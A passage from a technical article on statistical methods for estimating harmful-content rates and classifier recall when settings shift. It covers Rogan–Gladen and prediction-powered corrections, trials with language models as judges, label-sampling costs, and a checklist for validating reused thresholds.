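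Saerens and colleagues devised an iterative version for calibrated scores. It starts from a guess at the new base rate, adjusts every probability with the odds formula, and uses their average as the next guess, repeating until the estimate barely changes. In their simulations, Wu and Resnick instead matched a mixture of the old score distributions to the new scores. They also describe median sweep, which applies a correction like Rogan and Gladen's at many thresholds and takes the median of the results. They note that it has worked well on some data but lacks a theoretical justification.

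Researchers can also check for label shift by comparing the estimates from several thresholds, which should be about the same if the assumption holds. In the earlier bell-curve example, harmless scores centre on 0 and harmful ones on 2. If the true base rate is 10 per cent and harmful scores have fallen by 0.5, thresholds of 0, 1 and 2.33 give estimates of 9.1, 7.8 and 5.4 per cent respectively. A researcher who saw this spread would know that the assumption had failed. Similar estimates would be less informative, because other kinds of shift can also produce them.

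Wu and Resnick also suggest running two independent classifiers. Each classifier produces two estimates, one assuming stable score distributions and the other assuming a stable calibration curve. The more plausible assumption is the one under which the two classifiers' estimates are closer. This method requires old labels for both classifiers but no new ones.

### Adding labels from the new setting

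Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed error rates by measuring the classifier's net error on a random labelled sample from the new setting. Write $a_j$ for the verdict on labelled item $j$ (1 for an alarm, 0 for none) and $y_j$ for its label. Then

$$\hat{\pi} = A + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - a_j)$$

If 0.40 per cent of all posts raise an alarm, and a labelled sample of 50,000 contains 260 harmful posts and 205 alarms, the correction adds the difference of 55/50,000, or 0.11 percentage points. This brings the estimated share of harmful posts to 0.51 per cent. A change in recall since the old setting does not bias the estimate, because the new labels already reflect the change.

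Adding a classifier's verdicts to human labels can improve the estimate only slightly. At a base rate of 0.5 per cent, 50,000 human labels alone leave an uncertainty of about 0.06 percentage points either way. Adding verdicts on millions of other posts from a classifier with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent reduces this only to about 0.05 points. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the classifier's contribution by a factor chosen to minimise the variance. For a nearly useless classifier the factor is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

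### Trials on language models used as judges

Most recent trials of these corrections concern language models that grade other models' answers. Counting correct answers poses the same statistical problem as counting harmful posts. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, and measured its error rates on a tenth of the human votes. The Rogan–Gladen correction reduced the average bias for all six chatbots, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true result 95 to 99 per cent of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and using the same human votes directly would have been at least as precise as the correction for all seven judges they examined.

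A harm classifier with few false alarms can save more human labelling. With a recall of 0.9, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and a base rate of 0.5 per cent, the variance formula implies that human labelling alone would need about 2.8 times as many random labels for an equally precise estimate.

The methods fail in opposite circumstances. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set between 30 and 70 per cent, while the test set stayed at about 51 per cent. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average, while a method that assumes a stable calibration curve was off by up to 14 points. The experiment favoured Rogan–Gladen because changing only the mix of labels does not change the error rates that method relies on. Prediction-powered inference, which needs a labelled sample with the same mix as the new data, was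 also biased in a similar simulation by Lee and colleagues. With such a sample, it is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when the error rates change. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4, graded Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to exam questions. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points.

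| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

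Correcting with shared error rates made every comparison less accurate than using the raw verdicts, and all four 95 per cent intervals excluded the true difference. In biology, the gap between Mistral Large's recall and false-positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so one set of rates did not fit both. Using separate rates corrected the overconfidence, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right in biology but overstated its size.

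A safety team that compares two chatbots with one guard model, or two platforms with one toxicity classifier, is in the same position. Fiedler recommends reporting the gap between recall and the false-positive rate for each model, with an interval. This would have exposed the problem in biology, but in maths the shared correction failed even though the intervals for the change in that gap included zero.

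### What the labels cost

To check whether recall has changed, someone has to find harmful posts that raised no alarm. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, a random sample of 100,000 posts contains about 100 harmful ones. If the classifier catches 70 of them, the 95 per cent margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$, or about 9 percentage points. Narrowing it to 3 points takes about 900,000 posts. An annotator who labels 600 comments an hour, as in the Digital Services Act study, would need 167 hours to label the first 100,000 posts.

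Reviewing only the alarms takes far less work than labelling every post, but it cannot measure recall. Suppose the 100,000 posts raise 170 alarms, of which reviewers confirm 70. If the classifier missed 30 harmful posts, its recall is 70 per cent, and if it missed 630, its recall is 10 per cent. The reviewers would see the same 170 alarms in both cases. They can calculate precision, which is 41 per cent. When harm is rare, they can also estimate the false-positive rate without labelling the remaining posts, because nearly all 100,000 are harmless. The 100 false alarms give a rate of about 0.1 per cent.

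Sampling by score reduces the cost of measuring recall. Wu and Resnick describe two ways to divide the labels, which are to take equal numbers from every score range or to use Neyman allocation. The latter gives more labels to ranges that contain many items or have a more even mix of harmful and harmless ones. Here is an invented sample of 20,000 from a million posts:

| Score range | Posts | Harmful posts | Posts labelled |
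|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 1,700 | 700 | 1,700 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 250 | 8,300 |
| Everything lower | 978,300 | 50 | 10,000 |

With these 20,000 labels, the researcher can estimate the recall of 70 per cent to within about 10 points, nearly as precisely as with 100,000 random labels. The researcher has to weight each label by the number of posts it represents, which is 1 above the threshold, 2.4 just below it and 98 in the lowest range. Without the weights, recall would appear to be about 87 per cent, because the sample over-represents alarms.

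The margin is approximate. Labelling 10,000 posts from the lowest range will usually turn up one harmful post or none. If it turns up none, the range could still contain about 290 harmful posts at 95 per cent confidence, and recall could be as low as 56 per cent.

The saving also depends on how well the classifier ranks posts. If all 300 missed posts scored in the lowest range, perhaps because they use a new code word, the same 20,000 labels would leave a margin of about 24 points. A random sample of that size would leave a slightly smaller margin, 20 points. Sampling by score is therefore least useful for the harm that the classifier detects worst. User reports and keyword searches can turn up examples of this harm, but nobody knows what share of it they find, so they cannot be used to estimate recall.

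### Checking a new setting step by step

An operator can test the assumptions behind a reused threshold in roughly this order, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. Score a stored set of texts again with the classifier as it runs in the new setting. Matching scores support the assumption that the software is the same.
2. Ask the new raters to label a few hundred items from the old setting without seeing the old labels. This tests whether people still judge the same content in the same way. If they don't, the operator needs to settle the definition of harm before measuring anything else.
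3. Draw a random sample of new traffic and review its alarms. This tests whether harmless items still score as they did. With a 1 per cent cap and 3,000 harmless items, 19 to 41 false alarms would be consistent with the old threshold. If the number falls outside that range, reset the threshold and check it on a fresh sample.
4. Label a sample drawn by score, including low scores, and weight the results. Comparing recall with its old value tests whether harmful items still score as they did. Comparing the harmful share in each score range with the old one tests whether the calibration curve has stayed the same.
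5. Use the same labels to find the highest recall that any threshold achieves within the false-alarm cap. This tests whether the ranking has survived. If that recall is too low, the setting needs a different or retrained classifier.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the main languages, groups and kinds of harm, as far as the labels allow. This tests the assumption that one threshold can serve them all.
7. If the purpose is a count, compare the Rogan–Gladen estimate from the old error rates with an estimate from the new labels. A clear difference means that the old rates no longer apply.
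8. Follow up some flagged and unflagged posts to see whether the people they targeted reported them, stopped posting or came to harm. This tests whether the label still stands for the harm that the operator wants to prevent.
9. Repeat step 3 on a schedule, step 4 less often, and both after every software or policy change. This tests whether the new setting is still the one the operator measured.
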